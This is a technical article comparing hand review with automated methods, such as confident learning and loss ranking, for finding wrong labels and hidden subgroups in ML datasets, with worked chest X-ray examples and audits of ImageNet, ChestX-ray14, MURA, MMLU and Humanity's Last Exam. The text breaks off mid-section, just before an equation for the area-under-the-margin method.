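# Auditing training data and labels for errors and hidden subgroups: hand review compared with automated discovery

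## Wrong labels and hidden subgroups

In a labelled dataset, each item, such as a photograph, medical scan or piece of text, carries a label stating what it is or contains. Engineers use these datasets to train and test machine-learning models. A dataset audit checks for faults that would teach a model the wrong thing or give a false picture of how well it works. Auditors look for wrong labels and for hidden subgroups, which are sets of items that share a meaningful property not recorded in any label or metadata field. A model may fail on such a subgroup while its average score looks good. Much of the literature calls these subgroups "slices". Medical papers often use the term "hidden stratification", as Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) do in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

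A hospital might use 1,000 chest X-rays, each labelled either "collapsed lung" or "normal", to test a classifier, a model that assigns each item to one of a fixed list of classes. For each X-ray, the classifier computes a predicted probability for each label, say 0.8 for "collapsed lung" and 0.2 for "normal", and chooses the label with the higher probability.

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, which is a realistic figure. Software often extracts the labels of medical images from written reports, and *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) points out that this introduces errors. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* compared automatically extracted labels with the consensus of three radiologists on 1,344 chest X-rays sorted into normal and abnormal. The two matched 96.95% of the time, which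 leaves about 30 mismatches per 1,000. Individual readers matched each other slightly less often (94.83%), so a mismatch alone does not prove that a label is wrong.

Now suppose that 100 of the films come from a portable bedside machine, that no field records this, and that the classifier does badly on them. All 100 labels may be correct. If so, fixing labels would not help these patients, and nobody would know about the problem.

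### What counts as a label error

A label error is a label that competent reviewers, following the dataset's own rules, agree is wrong or missing. An ambiguous item is one on which competent reviewers disagree, so no single label is correct. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that vision researchers have long used as a standard test. Some errors were easy to judge, such as a photograph of a suspension bridge labelled "pier".

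A harder case in the same collection is a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". It is actually a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. Lay reviewers might well disagree about it and mark it as ambiguous, but it has one right answer, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A very small collapsed lung, by contrast, can be ambiguous even to trained readers. In *The diagnostic value of grey-scale inversion technique in chest radiography*, agreement between an experienced radiologist and two residents was generally higher for large collapses than for those under 3 cm. If competent readers still disagree after a careful look, the film is ambiguous, even if a CT scan of the same patient would show whether the lung had collapsed.

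In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated errors from legitimate disagreement in text labels. They asked four annotators to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and to write a reason for each label. A month or more later, the same people judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written which. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their reason. One item states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and asks whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "contradiction" and later withdrew it, though two colleagues found the reasoning acceptable. This test counts the label as an error, but a vote among the other three would have kept it, so the definition of error matters even with only four annotators. Across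 500 items, the annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, and the items still averaged 1.5 surviving labels each, so much of the disagreement was not error. For items with more than one surviving label, a soft label, which gives each possible label a probability based on several reviewers' answers, keeps information that a single label loses.

Whether a label is missing depends on the labeling rules. In an ImageNet photograph correctly labeled "computer mouse", Volkov and colleagues found seven further classes, among them a keyboard, a mobile phone and a window shade. Those seven labels are missing only if the rules require one for every noticeable object rather than one per image. The same problem is larger in object detection, where annotators draw a box around each object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four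 detection datasets and found far more missing boxes than wrong classes. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, they counted 22,710 missing boxes when they included every object, and 961 when they kept only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed. Some of the missing boxes were in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked "don't care", so they are not errors under the dataset's own rules.

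A schema is the list of labels a dataset uses, together with the rules for applying them. A reviewer of the 1,000 films may feel that a lung that has almost re-expanded after treatment should count as normal. If the schema counts any remaining air as a collapse, the label is right and the reviewer disagrees with the schema. Schemas often don't cover a case at all. Volkov and colleagues' annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun, and no label for it could be right or wrong until the team made a rule (toy and pictured guns count, but are marked as such). Schemas can also produce disagreement where readers may see much the same thing. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, novice radiologists used the broad label "decreased translucency" in 31 to 51 cases, while experienced ones never used it, preferring narrower terms such as "infectious infiltrate".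 Relabelling those films one by one would leave the schema that caused the disagreement unchanged.

### How an average hides a failing subgroup

Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of the 900 ordinary films but only 50% of the 100 bedside films, which is no better than chance. It gets 855 + 50 = 905 of the 1,000 films right, so its overall accuracy is 90.5%. Most readers would take that for a decent model whose errors are evenly spread.

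Overall accuracy is an average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by size:

overall accuracy = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

A group that makes up a tenth of the data therefore lowers overall accuracy by only a tenth of its own decline. An overall accuracy of 90.5% is consistent with an accuracy on the bedside films as low as 5% (if the model gets all 900 others right) or as high as 100% (if it gets 805 of the others right). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues make the same point about other summary measures, such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model identifies. They found poor performance in subgroups that were rare, had less accurate labels, showed only subtle signs, or lacked a spurious correlate, which is a feature that tends to appear with the labelled condition but isn't part of it, such as the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung.

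Recording more metadata helps, up to a point. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier for enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays. Accuracy was 0.87 overall and at least 0.80 in every group defined by sex, age, race, body weight or other recorded fields. An automated search found a group with an accuracy of 0.61. However, the model had classified nearly every X-ray in that group as positive, and the search used the model's predictions as one of its inputs, so the group may partly be a collection of positive predictions rather than a kind of patient. The result is worth following up, but it does not yet show who is at risk.

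### Errors in test data and errors in training data

Wrong labels in test data leave the model as it was and spoil the measurement. Imagine a different classifier that is right on 95% of films of every kind, and a test set in which 5% of the labels are wrong. If the two sorts of mistake are independent, its measured accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The first term covers right answers on correctly labelled films, and the second covers wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. The total is again 90.5%, so a model that performs well on all patients but is scored against faulty labels has the same measured accuracy as a model that fails on half its bedside patients.

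As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the ImageNet images that every one of 66 classifiers got wrong and found that 61% were mislabeled, compared with about 11% of images overall. Language-model tests show the same pattern. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), several popular tests, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, had more flawed questions than the number of errors leading models were reported to make on them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average.

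Wrong test labels affect models' rankings less than their scores. Penquitt and colleagues found rankings largely stable after their corrections, and in Guo's correction of one difficult dataset derived from ImageNet, the top ten models moved by at most two places. Rankings can still change: *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) warned that where errors are common, the model with the best score may not be the best model. A few wrong test labels are often acceptable when choosing between two models, but not when deciding whether a model is good enough for patients.

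Wrong labels in training data change the model itself, whereas wrong test labels change only its measured performance. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the two effects separately in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*. In one experiment they kept a trained model fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels. In the other they flipped training labels before training and left the test labels intact. Calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, shifted in both experiments. The shift was larger for the smallest demographic group than for the largest, even though they flipped labels at the same rate for everyone.

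### Random and systematic errors

If the hospital had trained a classifier on its 1,000 films, the pattern of the errors would have mattered as well as their number. If 100 wrong labels were scattered at random, about nine in ten labels would still be right among films that look alike, and a classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of film would learn the right one. If the same 100 errors all fell on the 100 bedside films, every label in that group would be wrong, and the classifier would learn the wrong label. A check that compares the classifier's predictions with the labels would then miss these errors, because the two would agree. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes this weakness in model-based error detection.

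Real errors are rarely pure chance. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the error in the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

error = β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendency (someone without medical training always marks a true claim about vitamin D as false), and σ is a momentary slip (someone knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but clicks the wrong button). Only σ behaves like random noise. If one radiologist with an odd labelling habit labelled all the bedside films, the resulting errors would be concentrated in that subgroup. In a statistical version of the model fitted to Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. That figure is probably too high, because the ambiguous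 items were identified from the annotators' own answers.

Experiments mostly support the idea that systematic label errors do more harm than random ones. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, corrupted the outlines of heart chambers in ultrasound images. Random corruption had little effect on the trained model, while consistent corruption of one structure had more. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared labels produced by an image-and-text model with random flips at the same error rate. The model's labels gave worse results on tissue slides and skin lesions but slightly better ones on chest X-rays. Random errors can also do harm. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review, cites a study in which randomly flipping 2% of labels significantly affected predictions from chest X-rays.

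The harm from wrong labels in a subgroup depends largely on whether the model can tell that subgroup apart. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms from three makers of scanner, whose images a model can distinguish perfectly. For one maker at a time, they relabelled as "not dense" 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories. When they did this to Fujifilm images, 2.7% of the total, the share of dense Fujifilm cases that the model caught fell from 0.923 to 0.750, while results for the largest maker, Hologic, hardly changed. When the errors fell on a random third of all images, which no model could pick out, the loss was under one point, because the model learned the right rule from the other patients. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical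 Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the same pattern for missed diagnoses.

Stanley and colleagues also found that label errors do harm in the validation set, which engineers use to choose the probability threshold above which the model reports a positive. When Hologic's training labels were corrupted but the validation labels were clean, the model still caught 89.8% of dense Hologic cases. When the validation labels had the same errors, it caught 51.8%, because correct detections were counted as false alarms and the procedure set the threshold far too high.

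### Hand review and automated search

Both hand review and automated discovery can be used to look for wrong labels and hidden subgroups. A radiologist can reread a sample of films to find wrong labels, or look through the films the classifier got wrong and notice that many were taken at the bedside. Software can flag films whose recorded label has a low predicted probability. To look for subgroups, it usually starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each item so that similar items get similar numbers. Clustering then groups items whose numbers are close together, and the auditor checks the accuracy within each group.

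One reason to automate is the time that hand review takes. The readers of the 1,344 chest films needed 2.3 hours on average. At that pace, one person would need about 380 hours to check the 223,228 films in Bissoto and colleagues' full dataset once for a single yes-or-no label. But software cannot settle what a flagged film shows or whether a cluster is meaningful, so in most practical audits an algorithm narrows the search and people judge what it finds. Volkov and colleagues gave their annotators suggestions from models, and on a set of difficult images where a language model disagreed with the annotators, they accepted or added its answer about half the time.

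Precision and recall measure how well any such search works. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, or of reported subgroups that are real. Recall is the share of all wrong labels, or of all real subgroups, that the search finds. If software flags 50 of the 1,000 films and 24 of them have wrong labels, its precision is 48%. If the dataset has 30 wrong labels, its recall is 80%. An auditor can calculate precision by checking the 50 flagged films, but recall also requires an estimate of how many errors remain among the 950 unchecked films.

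## Reviewing a sample by hand

The most direct way to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong is to check a random sample of them. If reviewers check 200 of the hospital's 1,000 films and find six wrong labels, the best estimate for the whole set is 3%, or 30 films. Checking a random sample of the 950 films that the software did not flag would show roughly how many errors it missed.

The auditor writes the decision rules and draws the sample. At least two people then review each item without seeing its existing label. The auditor settles their disagreements and reports the error rate with an interval that accounts for sampling variation.

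### Rules and sampling

Hand review starts with written rules for accepting a label, because the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked the labels in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, under two rules. The lenient rule accepted a label if the film could plausibly show the finding. The strict rule was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice. Of the films labelled "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy area in the lung, 66% passed the lenient rule and 36% passed the strict one. The same radiologist reviewed the same films under both rules. If nobody writes the rule down, each reviewer will apply a different one, and the auditor can later pick whichever suits the results.

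It helps to look at some data before writing the rules. Oakden-Rayner first looked through about 100 random images for each label to learn the common problems, then used different images for the count so that the images used to write the rules did not affect the result.

The rules for reviewing exam questions can be a fixed series of checks. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, audited a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that was long a standard measure of language models. Their reviewers checked whether the question and the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and only then compared that option with the recorded answer. This gave every fault a type, such as "no correct answer" or "multiple correct answers", which helps whoever has to fix it.

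Random sampling keeps the auditor from picking items that look suspicious, which would inflate the estimated error rate, or items that are easy to check, which would probably lower it. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how language models cope with misleading context, selected 150 of its 959 questions for review before anyone had reviewed any. It selected them by ranking the questions in a pseudorandom order with a stated seed, without considering how models had answered them.

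The sample should also include items with every label. MURA is a collection of 40,561 X-ray images of arms, hands and shoulders labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The MURA team reviewed 100 studies labelled abnormal and found worn joints in 35, which gave the impression that the labels covered joint disease. Oakden-Rayner sampled the normal studies as well and found that only 60% of the studies with worn joints were labelled abnormal.

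The auditor also has to decide whether to sample X-ray films or patients. In ChestX-ray14, 0.5% of the patients account for 10% of the films, probably because many of them were in intensive care and were X-rayed every day. A random sample of films gives the error rate among films. To get the error rate among patients, the auditor should draw patients at random and then one film from each.

Auditors often draw a fixed number of items from each group so that small groups get enough attention. They then have to weight the results by group size. Suppose one subject has 100 questions, 20% of them faulty, and another has 900, 5% of them faulty. If reviewers check 100 from each, 12.5% of the questions they see will be faulty, but the rate for the whole test is

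0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065

Gema and colleagues checked 100 random questions in each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of those questions had errors, but they estimated that only 6.49% of the full test did, because the larger subjects tended to have lower error rates.

### Independent reviewers

Reviewers who can see the existing label tend to accept it, so a careful auditor hides it. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 MURA studies without seeing the original labels and could count both false positives and false negatives. This was impractical for ChestX-ray14, where many of the 14 findings are rare and several overlap, so the check there was limited to whether each film showed the finding in its label. It could identify wrong labels but not count missing ones, although a first look had revealed many hernias with no "hernia" label.

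A second reviewer guards against the mistakes of the first. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and a lone reviewer misjudges 2% of films at random. The audit will report an error rate of

0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.049

which is well over half as much again as the true rate. If two such reviewers work separately and a label counts as wrong only when both reject it, the figure falls to 2.9%. Real reviewers do worse than this, because they tend to slip on the same difficult films.

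Auditors can settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a more senior expert. MURA used the majority vote of three radiologists to label a test set of 207 cases. A vote gives an answer even when an item is ambiguous, so it helps to allow "undecided" as an outcome. *HLE-Verified*, a correction of the expert-level question set Humanity's Last Exam, did this. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several language models tried to solve it eight times, and a second group of experts weighed the results. They kept a question unchanged only if they found nothing wrong with it or its answer, and put questions they could not settle in a separate group, with a note of the expertise needed.

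### The interval around an error rate

Six errors in 200 films do not show that exactly 3% of all the labels are wrong, since another 200 films might have contained three errors or ten. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It includes every true error rate *p* that fits the observed rate *r*, in the sense that *r* lies within *z* standard errors of *p*:

|r − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

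Here *n* is the number of items in the sample, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For six errors in 200, this is

(0.03 + 0.0096 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192

or 1.4% to 6.4%. The hospital's 1,000 films may therefore have anywhere from 14 to 64 wrong labels. (The true interval is about a tenth narrower, because the reviewers have already checked a fifth of the films.) Halving its width takes about four times as many items: 24 errors in a sample of 800 from a large dataset would give 2.0% to 4.4%. The size of the dataset hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 200 items say about as much about a million films as about 10,000.

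A simpler formula, r ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n), appears in many textbooks but fails when errors are rare. The *MisleadQA* audit confirmed one faulty question in 150. The simple formula gives an interval from −0.6% to 2.0%, which includes impossible negative rates, while Wilson's formula gives 0.1% to 3.7%. Both intervals are approximate because the team sampled some groups of questions more heavily than others. If a sample has no errors, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the auditor were certain. In one group of 200 questions, the *MisleadQA* team checked 15 and found no errors, but by Wilson's formula, up to 20% of the group could still be faulty.

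The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If reviewers overlook a third of the errors, or the rules are too lenient, the whole interval will be shifted away from the true error rate.

### How a sample misses a small subgroup

A sample that is large enough to estimate an error rate may contain no member of a small subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share *q* of a large dataset, the chance that *n* random items include none of its members is

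(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

For a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of the data and a sample of 200, that is 0.995<sup>200</sup> = 0.37. More than a third of such samples would miss the subgroup completely. For a 95% chance of including at least one member, the sample needs

ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

items, or about 600.

A reviewer can rarely recognise a pattern from one member of a subgroup. A sample of 600 contains three members on average, and a reviewer who sees three odd films over several sessions has little reason to connect them, let alone to suspect that a model does badly on all films of that kind. If a reviewer needs five examples to notice the pattern, the sample has to grow to about 1,830 for a 95% chance of containing them.

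Reviewers can miss larger subgroups too. A sample of 200 from the hospital's films would include about 20 from the bedside machine, but a reviewer who is only checking labels has no reason to note how a film was taken. A free-text comment field is easy to add and lets reviewers record it.

### What agreement between reviewers means

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two radiologists review the same 200 labels and each rejects 12, but only six labels are rejected by both. They agree on 188 labels, or 94%, even though each accepted half of the labels the other rejected.

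Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between two reviewers after accounting for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Two people who each reject 6% of labels at random would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the time. The observed agreement here is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.47.

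Kappa has the opposite weakness when errors are very rare. In the *MisleadQA* audit, both annotators passed 149 of the 150 questions, and one annotator rejected the other question. They agreed on 99.3% of the questions, but kappa is exactly 0 because they never rejected the same question. One disputed question is too little evidence to conclude that the annotators were guessing, so an audit should report the raw counts along with kappa.

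Gema and colleagues had three people review the same questions in five subjects where errors were common, which makes kappa more informative. Kappa for whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The kinds of error they found fit this pattern. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C was marked correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C was marked wrong, an error that anyone who knows the notation can see.

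Low agreement can come from bad rules, ambiguous items or unqualified reviewers. If the rules are at fault, the disagreements usually cluster around one kind of case, and a new rule settles them, as it did for the toy guns in ImageNet. If experienced reviewers still disagree under clear rules, the items are probably ambiguous and need soft labels. If specialists agree with each other but novices do not, the audit needs more specialists. Asking reviewers to write down their reasons helps to tell these causes apart. High agreement does not prove that reviewers are right, since people with the same gap in their knowledge can make the same mistake.

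Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues recommend having several people label a small set of representative examples before the main labeling begins, to measure how well they agree. The level of agreement helps establish what accuracy is realistic and how many annotators each item needs. The researchers expect annotators to agree closely on large, mostly healthy organs such as the liver, and less on small structures such as lung nodules. Some disagreements come from terminology, since "opacity" on a chest X-ray means different things in different countries.

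### One radiologist's audit of two medical datasets

ChestX-ray14's makers used software to extract its labels from radiologists' reports, and told users to expect accuracy above 90%. Oakden-Rayner checked 50 films for each label. The table gives the share of labels the review confirmed, next to the share the makers had reported.

| Label | Lenient rule | Stricter rule | Makers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
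| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

With 50 films per label, the intervals are wide, but many of the gaps between the two sets of figures are wider. For atelectasis under the stricter rule, the Wilson interval runs from 37% to 63%, far below 99%. The figures measure different things, because the dataset's makers compared their labels with written reports and Oakden-Rayner compared them with the images. A report may leave out a finding that everyone already knows about, or consist only of the words "no change compared to previous", so even perfect extraction from the reports would produce labels that do not match the films.

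The most useful findings were about what the labels meant. "Emphysema" is a lung disease, but 86% of the films with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. From the error rate alone, the label would look very noisy, but a radiologist could see that the software had confused two conditions. The dataset also labels "pneumonia", "consolidation" and "infiltration" separately, although radiologists can rarely tell them apart on an image without clinical information. Oakden-Rayner found no pattern in how the dataset used these three labels.

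The collapsed-lung label looked accurate but hid a subgroup of patients who already had a chest drain. Their films made up 80% of those correctly labelled, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among films without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. The sample of 50 included a dozen or so of these films, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Still, the drains were easy to see, and a model trained on these labels might learn to recognise only the drains.

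MURA's labels came from radiologists who marked each study while reading it for patient care. In the 714 studies Oakden-Rayner reviewed, the radiologists had caught 92% of fractures but only 60% of worn joints. Nobody had told them what "abnormal" meant, and many of them apparently took "normal" to mean "normal for the patient's age". By that rule, it is correct to label an elderly patient's worn joint normal, and the fault lies in the documentation, which did not state the rule.

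All these figures depend on one reader, who had no access to patients' histories and worked from compressed images in which the heart often appeared as a solid white shape. Some of the mismatches are surely that reader's mistakes or matters of opinion. When another team relabelled a set of ChestX-ray14 films, individual radiologists also matched the new labels poorly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1) between 0.35 and 0.44. The dataset's original labels scored 0.288, which is worse than a typical radiologist but closer to the radiologists' scores than to a perfect 1.

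### Expert checks of question sets

Written questions are easier to check than X-rays because a reviewer can often look up the answer. Gema and colleagues' 14 experts reviewed 5,700 of the test's 14,042 questions and traced them to their original sources where possible. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions they checked had some fault, and about a third had the wrong answer recorded. The recorded answer to one question was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Leaving out the faulty virology questions raised the scores of ten leading models from 0.55–0.60 to 0.86–0.93.

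Many of the errors had traceable causes. In college chemistry, software had sometimes split multi-line questions, turning the last part of the question into option A and dropping option D. Some econometrics questions referred to an equation that was missing from the text. Law questions assumed American law without mentioning it, and a reviewer who makes the same assumption can easily miss this.

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder to check, and estimates of its error rate vary widely. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a review by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI, and judged that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading. The exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes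 on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the exam, report their own audits in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They let the question writers answer objections, and estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam. For biology, chemistry and health it was 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule rather than the questions.

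The figure for physics is similar. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible (Wilson interval 10% to 25%). The sample contained only text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the result may not hold for the rest of the physics section.

*HLE-Verified* covered all 2,500 exam questions instead of a sample. Its experts passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689, more than a quarter, undecided. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, because some had errors only in the worked explanation. The undecided share varied widely by subject. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, the experts could determine whether the answer was correct for nearly all, and found about 37% wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not determine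 this for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of these questions.

### Where human reviewers fall short

Reviewers overlook things even in their own field. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) reports that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. These happen when the finding is faint, when the reader does not search the whole image, or when the reader finds one abnormality and becomes less likely to see a second. The last cause matters for datasets such as ChestX-ray14, where one film may need several labels. Fatigue presumably makes such errors more common in long sessions. An auditor can check for it by repeating some early items, unannounced, near the end and seeing whether the answers change.

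Experts are expensive, and not every task needs them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that laypeople can find surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations, and suggest that novices could label training data while specialists concentrate on the test set, where accuracy matters more. Oakden-Rayner argues that reviewing a small sample once, when the dataset is built, costs little compared with building it.

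For research-level mathematics, reviewing even a small sample takes a lot of work. FrontierMath is a set of problems written and vetted by mathematicians, and each problem typically takes a specialist several hours to solve. If each review took three hours, two reviewers who each checked 350 problems would need 2,100 hours in total. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions. If those are eight different problems, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of flawed problems in the whole set is 12% to 39%.

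The real error rate was probably higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. A month later, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The later review may have counted smaller faults as errors, but the problems' original authors, the peer reviewers and the second reviewers had probably missed many serious ones.

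## Flagging wrong labels automatically

Reviewers who check labels in random order spend most of their time on labels that are right. A flagging method is an algorithm that ranks or selects the items whose labels are probably wrong, so that reviewers can check those first. Most such methods rely on a trained model. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods going back to 1972 and traces most of them to the assumption that a wrong label should be harder for a model to learn than a right one, because it breaks the regularities the model learns from the dataset. The methods differ mainly in how they measure that difficulty.

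### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one of the best-known methods. The method uses the labels and, for every item, a predicted probability for each class. It estimates how many items of each true class are labeled as each other class, then flags the items that are probably mislabeled.

Those probabilities have to come from a model that did not train on the item, because a model trained on a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" may have memorised the label. The auditor therefore splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict labels for the fourth. The auditor repeats this with each part held out in turn, so that every item gets a prediction.

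The next step is to set a threshold for each class *j*, equal to the average predicted probability of *j* among the items labelled *j*. Suppose a dataset has 120 photographs labelled "cat" and 80 labelled "dog". If the average predicted probability of "cat" is 0.8 among the photographs labelled "cat", and that of "dog" is 0.6 among those labelled "dog", those are the thresholds. The model is less confident about dogs, so a lower probability is enough to suggest that a photograph shows one.

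The method then builds a table that counts items by their given label and by the class whose threshold they reach. An item that reaches several thresholds goes to the most probable of those classes, and an item that reaches none stays out of the count. A photograph labelled "cat" with a predicted probability of 0.65 for "dog" goes into the cat row and the dog column. A photograph labelled "dog" with 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" reaches neither threshold and stays out, although a plain comparison of label and prediction would flag it. For the 200 photographs, the table might look like this:

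| Given label | Confidently cat | Confidently dog | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| Dog | 6 | 54 | 20 | 80 |

The counts cover only 160 photographs, so the method scales each row up to its total:

dogs labelled "cat" = 10 × 120/100 = 12

cats labelled "dog" = 6 × 80/60 = 8

That makes 20 wrong labels in 200, an estimated error rate of 10%. By the table's estimates, the dataset contains about 84 real dogs (72 + 12) and 116 real cats (108 + 8), so about 14% of the dogs and 7% of the cats have the wrong label. The scaling assumes that the 40 uncounted photographs contain errors at the same rate as the others, but their true rate may well be higher because the model's predictions for them had low confidence.

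Finally, the auditor selects items for review. The simplest choice is the 16 photographs in the two off-diagonal cells. Another is to match the scaled estimate by taking the 12 photographs labelled "cat" with the lowest predicted probability of "cat" and the 8 labelled "dog" with the lowest predicted probability of "dog". This adds four from the uncounted group. Northcutt and colleagues found it useful to order the list by margin, the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely other class.

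Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds exactly the wrong labels even when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, provided each falls on the correct side of its threshold. The proof assumes that every dog has the same chance of being labelled "cat", whatever the photograph looks like. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that this assumption often fails in practice, because mistakes depend on the particular item as well as its class. Annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred photograph of a small dog than a sharp one of a Great Dane. The model will probably be unsure about the blurred one too, so labelling errors tend to occur where its predictions are least reliable.

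When Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet's training images, the largest counts mostly pointed to faults in the label list. The method counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles, and ImageNet has two separate classes called "maillot". The method also counted 416 images labelled "horned viper" as sidewinders, two snakes that lay reviewers struggle to tell apart. A large count shows that two labels overlap in practice, but a person has to decide whether the annotators or the label list caused the overlap.

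### Loss and behaviour during training

A simpler signal is the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For a classifier it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the given label. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The auditor reviews the items with the highest loss first. This ranking depends on how accurate the probabilities are. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports better detection after adjusting the probabilities to match actual frequencies.

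Loss is a reliable sign of a wrong label only until the model memorises the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by people. In the noisiest version, 39.4% of the labels they audited were wrong. After two passes through the data, the model's prediction differed from the label on 39.5% of the images, but after 40 passes it differed on only 0.6%. Over the same period, the chance that a random wrong label had a higher loss than a random right one fell from 98% to 76%. An auditor should therefore use the loss from early in training or from a model that was not trained on the item.

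Some methods record the whole course of training instead. Consider a photograph of a bird labelled "dog". Training on that photograph pushes the model towards "dog", while training on all the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird". Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, measure this conflict with the margin, which is the model's raw score for the given label minus its highest score for any other. They average it over all *T* passes through the data:

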